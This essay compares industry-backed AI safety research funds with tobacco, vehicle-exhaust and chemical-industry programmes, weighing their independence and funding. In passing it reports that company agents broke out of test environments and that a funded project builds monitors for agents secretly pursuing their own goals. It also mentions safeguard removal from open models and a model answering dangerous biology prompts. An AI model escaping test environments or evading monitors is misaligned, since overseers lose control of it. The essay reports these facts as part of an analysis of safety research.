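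Tobacco executives were franker in private. Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* quotes a Philip Morris memo that called the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) an industry "shield". In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the industry's lobbying group, wrote that for nearly 20 years the companies' strategy had been to create doubt about the charge that smoking harms health "without actually denying it". The strategy included calling for objective research as the only way to settle the question. Panzer thought it had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public.

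CTR was also useful to the companies' lawyers. From 1966 to 1990 it administered "Special Projects", which were separate from its ordinary grants and are not part of the $317 million. The US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended these projects and the companies approved them. In her 2006 judgment in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler treated the projects, along with the preparation of witnesses, as part of joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers. Scientists had more control over the ordinary grants, but for several years from 1978 CTR's lawyers also reviewed some of those applications.

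CTR closed because the companies' 1998 lawsuit settlements, first with Minnesota and then with many other states, required them to dissolve it. Kessler later ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers, and found that by January 1964 they knew scientists agreed that smoking caused lung cancer. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that her ruling also banned them from rebuilding CTR in another form.

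CTR's own effect on public opinion is harder to measure. The share of Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from 41% in January 1954 to 92% in 1999. In a 1970 study for R.J. Reynolds, 68% of smokers agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they didn't know. The companies' advertising could account for much of that confusion. The internal memos are better evidence of what executives hoped to gain from CTR than of what it achieved.

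*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large UK tobacco company. The document showed that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements did not work, but promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and truck makers set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to study how vehicle exhaust affects health. The EPA needed evidence to set pollution limits. The manufacturers needed it too, because the Clean Air Act barred them from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health. Each side had reason to distrust research the other had paid for, so they agreed to share the core costs about equally and let HEI run its own research. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate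 special prosecutor.

HEI's directors are independent of both sponsors. A research committee of outside scientists chooses the studies. A review committee that plays no part in that choice assesses the results and writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with them. HEI publishes results whether or not they show harm, and it does not recommend policies.

HEI's biggest test came after the EPA issued its first limits on fine particles in 1997. The agency had relied heavily on two studies of air pollution and death rates. One, by Harvard researchers, followed about 8,000 adults in six cities and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The other used data from the American Cancer Society and found a 17% difference. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality,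 so Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent check instead.

HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The researchers audited the data, repeated the original calculations and tested whether other differences between the cities could explain the deaths. In 2000 they reported increases of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the original figures. Vehicle makers, who had helped fund HEI, continued to do so after it confirmed the evidence for tighter pollution rules.

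HEI also published results that were awkward for regulators, and its record of publishing findings unwelcome to each sponsor makes it easier for both to believe. In 2002 scientists it funded at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimate of how much daily deaths rose with particle pollution. The corrected estimate was about half as large, and HEI published the new analysis with a further review. In 2015 an HEI study found that rats that breathed exhaust from modern diesel engines for most of their lives did not develop lung tumours.

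Joint funding did not replace regulation in this case. The check of the two pollution studies took about three years, and opponents could have used that time to argue that the science was unsettled. But the EPA had issued its limits before the check began. For most of CTR's existence, its funders faced no comparable regulator.

The UK has used a similar arrangement to study the health effects of mobile phones. Government bodies and companies such as Vodafone and BT jointly funded the research programme, and the health department managed it, according to the funding statement in *Cohort Profile*, a paper on teenagers' phone use.

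### Responsible Care

Chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a code of conduct that did not fund research, in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

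The industry's main US trade association required its roughly 180 members to adopt the programme. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress without outside checks. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

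King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that US factories must file with the EPA each year, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, so a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They then compared each factory with others of its kind:

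relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a factory of that size and type

A positive score meant that a factory polluted more than expected. Each company's score was the average of its factories' scores, with more weight for larger factories. King and Lenox measured improvement as the fall in this score from one year to the next.

Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than similar companies, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the study period. Other companies began to improve faster after Responsible Care started, but its members improved no faster than before.

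The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress on emissions is weaker. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. And if the programme drew critics' attention to companies outside it, it may have led those companies to cut pollution, making members look worse by comparison. King and Lenox can fairly conclude that they found no benefit for members' own emissions, but not that joining did harm.

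Responsible Care still earned credit. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative pointed out that a world summit in Johannesburg had formally recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. He also said the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King credits the Fuqua study with helping to improve Responsible Care, citing a federal government report.

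### Why members of a club do too little

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash explain programmes like Responsible Care as clubs. Members accept standards that go beyond the law, and in return they share a good name that outsiders can't use. But a member keeps its share of the good name even if it does very little.

Members of an industry club can be tempted to skip safety measures that would benefit the club as a whole. Suppose a safety measure would cost one company $3 million and improve the club's reputation by an amount worth $12 million to all its members combined. The club would gain $9 million overall. But if there are six members and they benefit equally, the company that pays gets back only $2 million and loses $1 million. With 160 members, about as many as Responsible Care had in 1996, it gets back $75,000. Small clubs have less of this problem, although even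 six members can be too many.

Clubs also attract companies with poor records, which have more to gain from belonging to a respectable group. This may be why the dirtier chemical companies joined. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that other companies can gain from an association's lobbying without joining. She found that associations imposed codes mainly in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe.

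Potoski and Prakash argue that clubs can prevent shirking by requiring outside audits, publishing the results and imposing penalties. They studied ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits, and found that certified US factories complied better with pollution laws than similar uncertified factories.

The American nuclear industry's safety body also seems to have worked. King and Lenox note that it had few members and the backing of a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

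### How the AI safety funds compare

The table compares the older programmes with the two AI safety funds.

| Programme | Who paid | Who oversaw it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | Tobacco companies | Company representatives | 1954 to 1999, when it paid its last grants |
| HEI | EPA and vehicle makers, about equally | Independent directors | Since 1980 |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies; no research fund | Chemical company executives | Since 1989 |
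| AISF | Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors | FMF board, appointed by member companies, since 2025 | Two rounds of grants since 2023 |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | AISI, a UK government body | One round of grants since 2025 |

Like CTR, the AISF has a manager that answers to a board of company representatives. It is less open in one respect, because CTR listed its scientific advisers in its annual reports, while the FMF did not name the people who reviewed the AISF's 2025 grants. But the AISF also has philanthropic donors, and there is no sign that company lawyers choose its projects. Its research is also much more relevant to the danger. CTR avoided the most damaging questions about cigarettes for years, whereas the AISF pays for better tests of what the most capable models can do.

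The Alignment Project is closer to HEI because a public body runs it and no company controls the money. But unlike HEI, it has no board independent of both government and industry, and the UK government wants AI to succeed commercially. Neither AI fund has had the steady income that allowed HEI to publish unwelcome results year after year.

FMF membership resembles Responsible Care more than either fund does. Members share a good reputation, and they can earn points on a safety scorecard simply by belonging. The FMF requires them to contribute money, but this doesn't limit what they build. Its six members can watch each other more easily than 160 chemical companies could, but outsiders have less information. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required every large factory to report its emissions, and there is no similar public record for comparing the safety of AI developers.

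The biggest difference from tobacco is that several AI developers openly say their products could be dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A company that has said this can't easily use a safety fund to deny the danger, but it could still use one to suggest that the danger is under control.

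Admitting a general risk is also different from disclosing particular evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments, but other technology companies have a worse record. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress, which allege that the company hid research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

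A company can also accept that a risk is possible and ask governments to wait for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent arguments of this kind with a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965. One example is a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The companies did not ask for such a delay when they launched the AISF, but funding research could make a later request for one sound more reasonable.

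HEI earned trust by publishing findings that were unwelcome to its sponsors, and the AI funds have yet to face a comparable public test. The Alignment Project may rarely face one, since much of its research looks for ways to make AI safer, and a failed method doesn't embarrass a donor. The AISF would face a much harder test if a grantee found that a donor's model could help someone make a biological weapon.

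## The case that the funds support independent science no one else would fund

Defenders of the joint funds can argue that the money pays for useful research, that the researchers are independent of the companies, and that nobody else would have paid for the work. If all three claims are true, the public gains from each payment, whatever the company's motives. A few projects have clearly been useful. How independent the researchers are depends a lot on which fund is paying, and it is hard to know whether anyone else would have paid for the work.

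### What the AI Safety Fund's grantees produced

For the AISF's first round, Meridian invited researchers who were developing new ways to test frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two of the results, both tests of what AI models know about dangerous biology.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus research and come with original photographs and microscope images. Advice on such problems is "dual-use", meaning it could help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon. Models from OpenAI and Google have outscored expert virologists on the test. A developer whose model does that well has a reason to add safeguards before releasing it.

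AI developers were still using the virology test more than two and a half years after Meridian announced the first grants. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam was among the strongest models on the 107 questions that don't require images. Its developers also used a newer test of knowledge about human pathogens, for which SecureBio supplied the human comparison. Beam scored 61% on that test, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field. First-round grants averaged about $333,000, so if SecureBio's was typical, the virology test was very good value for the money.

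A high score on a written test doesn't mean that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work. The FMF and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, paid for an experiment to test whether models can do this. In the experiment, novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with help from an AI model and others with only the internet. The FMF did not say whether any AISF money went into the experiment, so the work may not count as a result of the fund.

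Casper and colleagues raise a broader doubt about safety tests, citing a study that found many tests meant to measure how harmless AI systems are mostly measured general ability. This is less of a problem for the virology test, because the ability it measures is itself dangerous.

The other result came from Nemesys Insights, a company that wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, organised by the steps an attacker would have to take. In June 2025 the FMF was holding back the prompts and the related papers until a review determined whether publishing them would be dangerous.

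In the second round, the Frontier Model Forum chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, and SecureBio and Nemesys both won money again. At least six of the 11 projects are about biological or cyber threats. The California Institute of Technology is working on a way to detect proteins that mimic biological threats, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Other projects are about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and the University of Toronto is studying how punishment regulates groups of agents.

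These newer grants are harder to connect with published findings. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found that removing the safeguards from freely downloadable models increases the danger more for larger models, which is close to the subject of an AISF grant to the research group FAR.AI. The FMF awarded the second-round grants in November 2025, and Meridian limited the projects to a year, so many results should only now be arriving.

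### The Alignment Project's first 60 grants

The Alignment Project funds more theoretical work. Its 60 grantees include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. Another component tracks where information came from and how far to trust it.

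The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives affect behaviour, to examine questions such as what an AI system should remember. Developers can make a system forget things, which nobody can reliably do with a human employee, and this may give them new ways to control it.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and hope developers could use it to steer training towards safer models.

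They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the companies that paid into the fund could use the result to build stronger models. That wouldn't make the project bad, but useful research can advance capabilities as well as safety.

The grants are less than a year old, and work this theoretical can take years to produce results. For now, the best evidence of quality is how competitive the grants were. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60, or at most 7.5%. The AISF's second round was about as selective. Low acceptance rates don't guarantee good research, since a fund can attract many weak applications, but AISI also turned down 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted.

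### How quickly the money reached researchers

The AISF has been slow to award grants. Meridian's deadlines for the second round were 20 January 2025 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 31 January for AI agents, and the grants came about ten months later. Meridian closed down in the meantime, which probably explains part of the delay. Still, a researcher who had proposed to test the best models of January 2025 would have had to start with different ones by the time the grants came.

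The AISF gave out roughly $4.4 million a year from its launch to its November 2025 awards. The Frontier Model Forum lists only four news items about the fund since the launch, the last from December 2025. The Alignment Project moved much faster. AISI announced its grants five months after applications closed, although it had about eight times as many proposals to review.

The four founding companies got credit in the press in October 2023, but because of the delay, more than half of the money distributed so far went out two years later.

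### Who chooses the projects, and on what terms

In the second-round request for proposals on cybersecurity (*RFP*, 2024), Meridian described the AI Safety Fund as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy.

This is a better promise than many corporate grant programmes make, but by the time the money went out, the fund had passed from Meridian to the FMF and its company-appointed board. The FMF did not say whether Meridian had already ranked the proposals or whether FMF staff chose among them. If Meridian had ranked them, the takeover mattered little for this round, though it will matter more for whatever the FMF funds next.

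Meridian also restricted what grantees could study. The first round focused on model versions already in use, and Meridian kept that focus in the second round for cybersecurity and in the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents. The fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity was looser and allowed research on specialised tools for designing biological molecules.

A rule like this is reasonable because outsiders can rarely get access to anything else, and a deployed model can already harm people. But a researcher who finds a problem in a deployed model finds it too late to stop the release. The rule also excludes models that a company uses only in-house, along with most theoretical work and experiments on small models built for research.

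Applicants had to plan how they would handle dangerous findings, and they could limit access to their results if they gave a reason. This is reasonable for results that could help someone build a weapon, but the same procedure could delay a finding that is merely embarrassing, so it matters who decides. For the laboratory experiment with Sentinel Bio, the FMF let an independent board of biosafety and national security experts decide whether and when to release the results. That is a sensible arrangement, and the AISF would be more credible if it did the same for every sensitive project.

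The FMF's plan for the remaining $1 million to $3 million gives it more influence than it had over the earlier rounds. In an open call, researchers propose the questions. If the FMF instead identifies an "urgent bottleneck" and then looks for someone to work on it, the companies' association has chosen the question before any researcher is involved. It may choose well, because its members know where their own tests fall short, but they would also know which questions they would prefer nobody to ask.

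At the Alignment Project, AISI's staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. A company could influence these decisions only indirectly, through ties to an adviser or a reviewer.

The project does have another kind of awkward connection, because LawZero's founder, Bengio, is also one of the UK AI Security Institute's expert advisers on it. The institute does not list the advisers among those who judged proposals, and Bengio is one of the best-known AI researchers, so LawZero might well have won a grant anyway. Still, critics who object to company staff advising the AISF should apply the same standard here.

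### How selective funding could shape the field

Choosing which honest researchers to fund, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection", can tilt the published evidence without changing any result.

Suppose ten teams study whether a safeguard works. Five use a lenient method that usually finds it works, and five use a strict method that usually finds it doesn't. Each team can afford one paper a year, so readers see five papers on each side. Now a company gives the lenient teams enough money to publish three papers each a year. Readers then see 15 favourable papers and five unfavourable ones, although every author is honest and nobody has changed a conclusion.

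The effect can grow over time, because scientists who publish more win promotions and go on to review papers and edit journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies funded only scientists whose methods tended to find that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of these scientists became leaders in their field.

Companies can also fund good research on causes of a harm other than their own products. Coca-Cola funded work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but a public that hears mostly about exercise will worry less about sugar. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies have similarly supported research on how users spread misinformation, which draws attention away from the design of the platforms.

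The AISF could be doing this. Most of its second-round projects are about what terrorists, hackers or rogue agents might do with a powerful model. None of the 11 project titles mentions addictive chatbots, bad medical advice or copyright. None mentions synthetic content either, although the fund had asked for proposals on it, such as ways to label AI-generated images.

This pattern resembles that of AI companies' own research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability by five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers covered areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance or copyright, where people and businesses are already suing. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies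 have a financial reason to avoid these subjects, because the findings could hurt sales or invite regulation.

But the universities' figure was only 6%. If academics who are free to study these harms rarely do, company money can't be the whole explanation. Limited access to data is probably another part, because only the companies can see how millions of people use their products. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped fund both the study and the AISF, so at least one of the AISF's backers also pays for criticism of the companies' priorities.

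The comparison with Coca-Cola is also flawed because the virology test, unlike exercise research, measures the companies' own products, and a bad result may oblige them to pay for safeguards. I would be more suspicious of a fund that paid only for research on how users misuse chatbots.

Selective funding also predates these two funds and extends well beyond them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health. According to Casper and colleagues, it found that a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them. It asked readers to imagine a leading health conference largely paid for by tobacco companies, with many speakers who had taken tobacco money, as the equivalent of the conferences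 AI researchers attend every year.

Taking a company's money doesn't prove that a professor is biased. But if most of the field has financial ties to AI companies, a joint fund adds little to the companies' influence, and a grant from AISI may leave a researcher more independent than a grant directly from Google or Microsoft.

Readers can allow for researchers' funding ties only if they know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than 1,000 people whom Meta's research blog named as recipients of its grants or fellowships, but found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers. The researchers also found scientists who disclosed company funding but still declared no competing interests.

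The best test of selective funding would compare the proposals a fund accepted with those it rejected. It would show whether the AISF turned down critics of its donors more often than other equally qualified applicants. The Alignment Project would be easier to study because it accepted 60 proposals and rejected more than 700.

### Findings that embarrass a donor

A fund can also show its independence by funding research whose results a donor dislikes. The closest example is the virology test that AISF money helped to produce, on which donors' own models showed expert knowledge of dual-use virology. But developers now publish their own scores on such tests, and a high score can look like an achievement as well as a warning.

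Nemesys has been harsher about an FMF member, though no one has disclosed AISF funding for that work. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) includes Nemesys's assessment of an Amazon model. Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts about biology, and three experts scored each response without knowing its source or the others' scores. The model directly answered 78 of the prompts, including 44 that experts had marked as "should definitely refuse", a failure rate of 61%. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that is necessary for a biological attack but not sufficient.

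Amazon published these results, which counts in its favour. It isn't a listed AISF donor, but it appoints a member of the board that oversees the fund. Nemesys still won another AISF grant a few months after publication, so its unflattering report on Amazon's product evidently did not disqualify it.

FAR.AI, another grantee, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it could remove almost all the safeguards from models made by Google and OpenAI, both AISF donors. However, nothing links that work to its AISF grant.

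These cases make it unlikely that the AISF avoids everyone who criticises its donors, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when the fund itself pays for the criticism. They also do not involve the kind of finding that would hurt a company most, such as evidence that it released a model it knew to be dangerous. An outside researcher with access only to deployed models would have trouble finding such evidence in any case.

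### Would someone else have paid?

OpenAI's gift would pay for about 12 of the Alignment Project's grants, at an average of £450,000 each. The number could be higher, because AISI was still planning a second round when it announced the £27 million, and the average grant was smaller if it held some of that money back. The AISF made 23 grants in its two rounds, averaging $400,000. A company that contributed $2.5 million, the upper estimate for the average donor, paid for about six of them.

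The simplest defence is that these projects would not exist without the companies. AISI's rejections give this some support. It had far more applicants than it could fund, and OpenAI's grant went to proposals that had already passed AISI's review. Without OpenAI, AISI would probably have funded about 48 projects and rejected the 12 lowest-ranked ones, along with the 41 shortlisted proposals it did turn down.

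But most of these subjects have other funders, so a project that loses one grant can apply for another. The Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) puts its AI safety grants at $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, slightly more than the AISF's average. One of its four priorities is the safe interaction of humans with multiple AI systems, which overlaps with at least two of the AISF's second-round projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a separate AISI programme that gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, has made small grants for testing AI models, including $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. Coefficient Giving's $36 million for Redwood Research is nearly four times the total the AISF has given out.

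The University of Toronto's project illustrates the problem, because other funders were evidently willing to pay for similar research. Five months before the AISF awarded its grant, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported closely related work on whether AI models cooperate in groups. The paper acknowledged many funders, including the German research ministry, Canada's science research council, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, but not the AISF. That doesn't mean they would have paid for the Toronto project. Schmidt Sciences is also an AISF donor, though, so its money might have reached the same subject without the AISF.

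Meridian expected other philanthropists to be interested in strong proposals and asked applicants for permission to share them. This gave rejected applicants another chance at funding, but also suggests that the AISF was not the only possible source of money for the strongest proposals.

The question is harder to answer for established scientists. Bergemann, Morris and Ganguli would have gone on doing research without the Alignment Project, but perhaps not on alignment. The grant may have led them to change subject, which could be as valuable as adding a new researcher, but a rejected application to another funder would not show whether this had happened.

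A rough calculation shows how much depends on the other funders. Let *N* be the number of grants that a gift pays for, and *p* the chance that someone else would have paid for each. When that would have happened, the gift frees the other funder's money for its next choice, which is worth a fraction *r* of the original project. The research that the gift adds, measured in average grants, is then

*N* × [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *r*]

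The table applies this to OpenAI's 12 grants, assuming that the other funders' next choices are half as valuable (*r* = 0.5).

| Chance that someone else would have paid | Projects that exist only because of the gift | Money freed for other funders | Total research added, in average grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | £1.4 million | 10.5 |
| 50% | 6 | £2.8 million | 9 |
| 75% | 3 | £4.2 million | 7.5 |

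Nobody knows the true value of *p*, which surely differs between projects and is probably higher for a famous economist than for an unknown mathematician. But the total falls slowly as *p* rises, because the freed money usually goes to other safety research. The gift would add almost nothing only if other funders were ready to pay for nearly everything and had nothing else worth funding, which is hard to believe given more than 700 rejected applications.

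Company contributions probably add more new money to safety research than philanthropic contributions of the same size. If Schmidt Sciences had not paid into the AISF, it might have given the same sum to other safety researchers, whereas OpenAI would most likely have spent its $7.5 million on its ordinary business.

The UK government might not have made up the difference, though it could easily have afforded the £5.6 million. AISI has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, even though it had to turn away hundreds of applicants and another round would be an obvious opportunity to fund more good proposals. Other academic grants from AISI may fill part of the gap.

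The defence is stronger for the payments of 2023 and early 2026 than it may be for the next ones. If Anthropic's donation-matching programme sends large sums to safety research, a few million dollars from a company will make less difference.

The claim that no one else would fund this research is too strong. The contributions very probably paid for some research that would otherwise have happened later or not at all, but nobody can say which projects.

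### The case for funders outside the industry

Someone can accept all of this and still prefer the money to come from elsewhere. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which supports safety researchers at non-profits and universities, argues for this in *The case for independent AI safety funding*. It gives three reasons besides the companies' financial incentives.

One argument for funding safety research independently of AI companies is that outsiders may be more comfortable saying that a company is acting irresponsibly, and the public needs to hear from people who will. Another is that companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund cites the AISF as an example of this and lists subjects it thinks companies neglect, including alignment theory and detailed studies of how small models work. A third argument is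 that companies tend to fund established researchers and do little to train newcomers.

The AISF's record mostly supports this. Testing for dangerous abilities still dominated its second round, although that round also included projects on monitoring and overseeing AI agents. SecureBio and Nemesys won grants in both rounds. Meridian, however, said it was open to applicants without a track record, especially those with experienced advisers.

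The Alignment Project partly answers the objection about methods. It has taken money from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and spent much of it on the kind of theory that the AI Risk Mitigation Fund thought companies would neglect. The subjects funded seem to depend more on who chooses the projects than on who pays. But AISI's choices reflect its own preferences. Two of its advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise the project for seeking provable guarantees that AI systems are aligned, and researchers who think such proofs are impossible might want a different funder.

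A funder outside the industry can also keep paying after the companies lose interest, an advantage that good selection rules can't give an industry fund. The AISF's donors have announced no new money since 2023, so a researcher who hopes to spend ten years studying the companies' products can't count on the fund's support.

### Useful research and undeserved credit

The funds can support useful research even if the companies behind them receive too much praise. Critics and defenders often argue as if good research would prove that the companies deserve their praise, or excessive praise would prove that the research is a public relations exercise. A project's usefulness depends on what the researchers find and whether anyone acts on it, while the credit a donor deserves depends on how much it gave, what it sacrificed to give it, and how it behaves otherwise.

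SecureBio's virology test would be just as good if a foundation had paid for all of it. Developers can use it to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and that may one day prevent a disaster. But helping to pay for the test doesn't make Google and Microsoft more careful with their own models, so a minister who wants to know how careful they are will have to look at other evidence.

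## Proposals to make the credit match the contribution

A company can earn as much praise for a small contribution as for a large one, partly because outsiders rarely learn how much it gave. Publishing the amounts is the simplest remedy. More ambitious proposals would grade contributions by size, tie them to a company's spending or make them compulsory.

### Publishing the amount, date and form of payment

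Wang and colleagues want companies to report publicly on their voluntary commitments within six months of signing. A joint safety fund could adopt a similar rule and publish a yearly list of what each donor had promised and given, when it gave it, and whether it gave cash, computing power or access to its models. For the AISF and the Alignment Project, this would tell outsiders the value of six company contributions that they can't currently measure.

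OpenAI already publishes such figures for some gifts, so it is hard to see why the AISF's donors need more secrecy. In October 2026 it pledged $5 million towards a $15 million effort, with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). A month later it committed $2 million to a network studying AI's effects on children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reported that the researchers keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings.

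The form of payment matters because a company can get credit for giving a dollar when the gift cost it much less. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential US services defend themselves against cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) described the support as AI tools, training and technical aid. If half of the sum were tools counted at their normal price, and OpenAI could supply them for 40 cents on the dollar, the commitment would cost the company $700 million, assuming the rest was at full cost. A fund could report both the normal price of each contribution and its cost to the company.

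Listing payments by date would show how much of a pledge a company has paid so far. In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the first $500,000, or 1% of the total, had been paid.

One total per donor would reveal very little about a company's research plans, though companies could still object on that ground. A better objection is that publishing the totals might not change anyone's opinion, because consumers often ignore the size of a gift. They seem to notice it when they can compare it with what the giver can afford, so the list should also show each company's yearly costs. The fund should publish the list itself, because Yoon and colleagues found that a company that advertises its own gift can lose goodwill.

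### Scoring a gift by its size

Scorecards could use these figures to give more credit for larger contributions. Wang and colleagues pointed out that several yes-or-no tests can be combined into a finer scale.

Suppose a scorecard had a separate indicator for funding outside safety research, worth 1/30 of the total like each indicator on the White House scorecard. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project is about 0.009% of its yearly costs at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. If full marks required 1% of yearly costs, the gift would earn

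(0.009% ÷ 1%) × 3.3 ≈ 0.03 percentage points.

A scorecard could also award marks in bands, with a quarter for giving anything and another quarter each time the contribution reaches 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of costs.

| Scoring method | Percentage points for OpenAI's gift |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 3.3 |
| Bands | 0.8 |
| Proportional, full marks at 1% of costs | 0.03 |

Under the proportional method, a gift that paid for about 12 research projects earns almost no credit. Bands keep some credit for a first gift and add a reason to give more, but small changes near a boundary affect the score too much. At the second quarter's rate of spending, the same gift would have been 0.011% of OpenAI's costs and earned 1.7 points.

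Any score based on money also leaves out what the money buys. In 1997 the Council for Tobacco Research paid researchers an amount equal to 0.35% of cigarette makers' advertising spending. That is about 40 times the ratio for OpenAI's gift, although advertising was only part of the cigarette makers' costs. A scorecard based on size alone would have given the tobacco companies a high score for a fund that mostly avoided studying the dangers of smoking. Raters should therefore grade a fund's independence separately and publish both results.

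### Percentage pledges

A company could also commit in advance to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an October 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. The money would pay for work such as making AI systems more reliable, testing whether they are aligned, and defending society against misuse. In-house work counts, so a company could reach the target without giving any money to outsiders.

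No leading developer appears to have adopted the target. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its R&D computing power, which is less than a fifth of the target, although computing is only part of a research budget.

OpenAI had made a smaller promise of this kind three months earlier. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes it as 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years, for aligning superintelligent AI. Because OpenAI tied the pledge to what it had in 2023, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company grew. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

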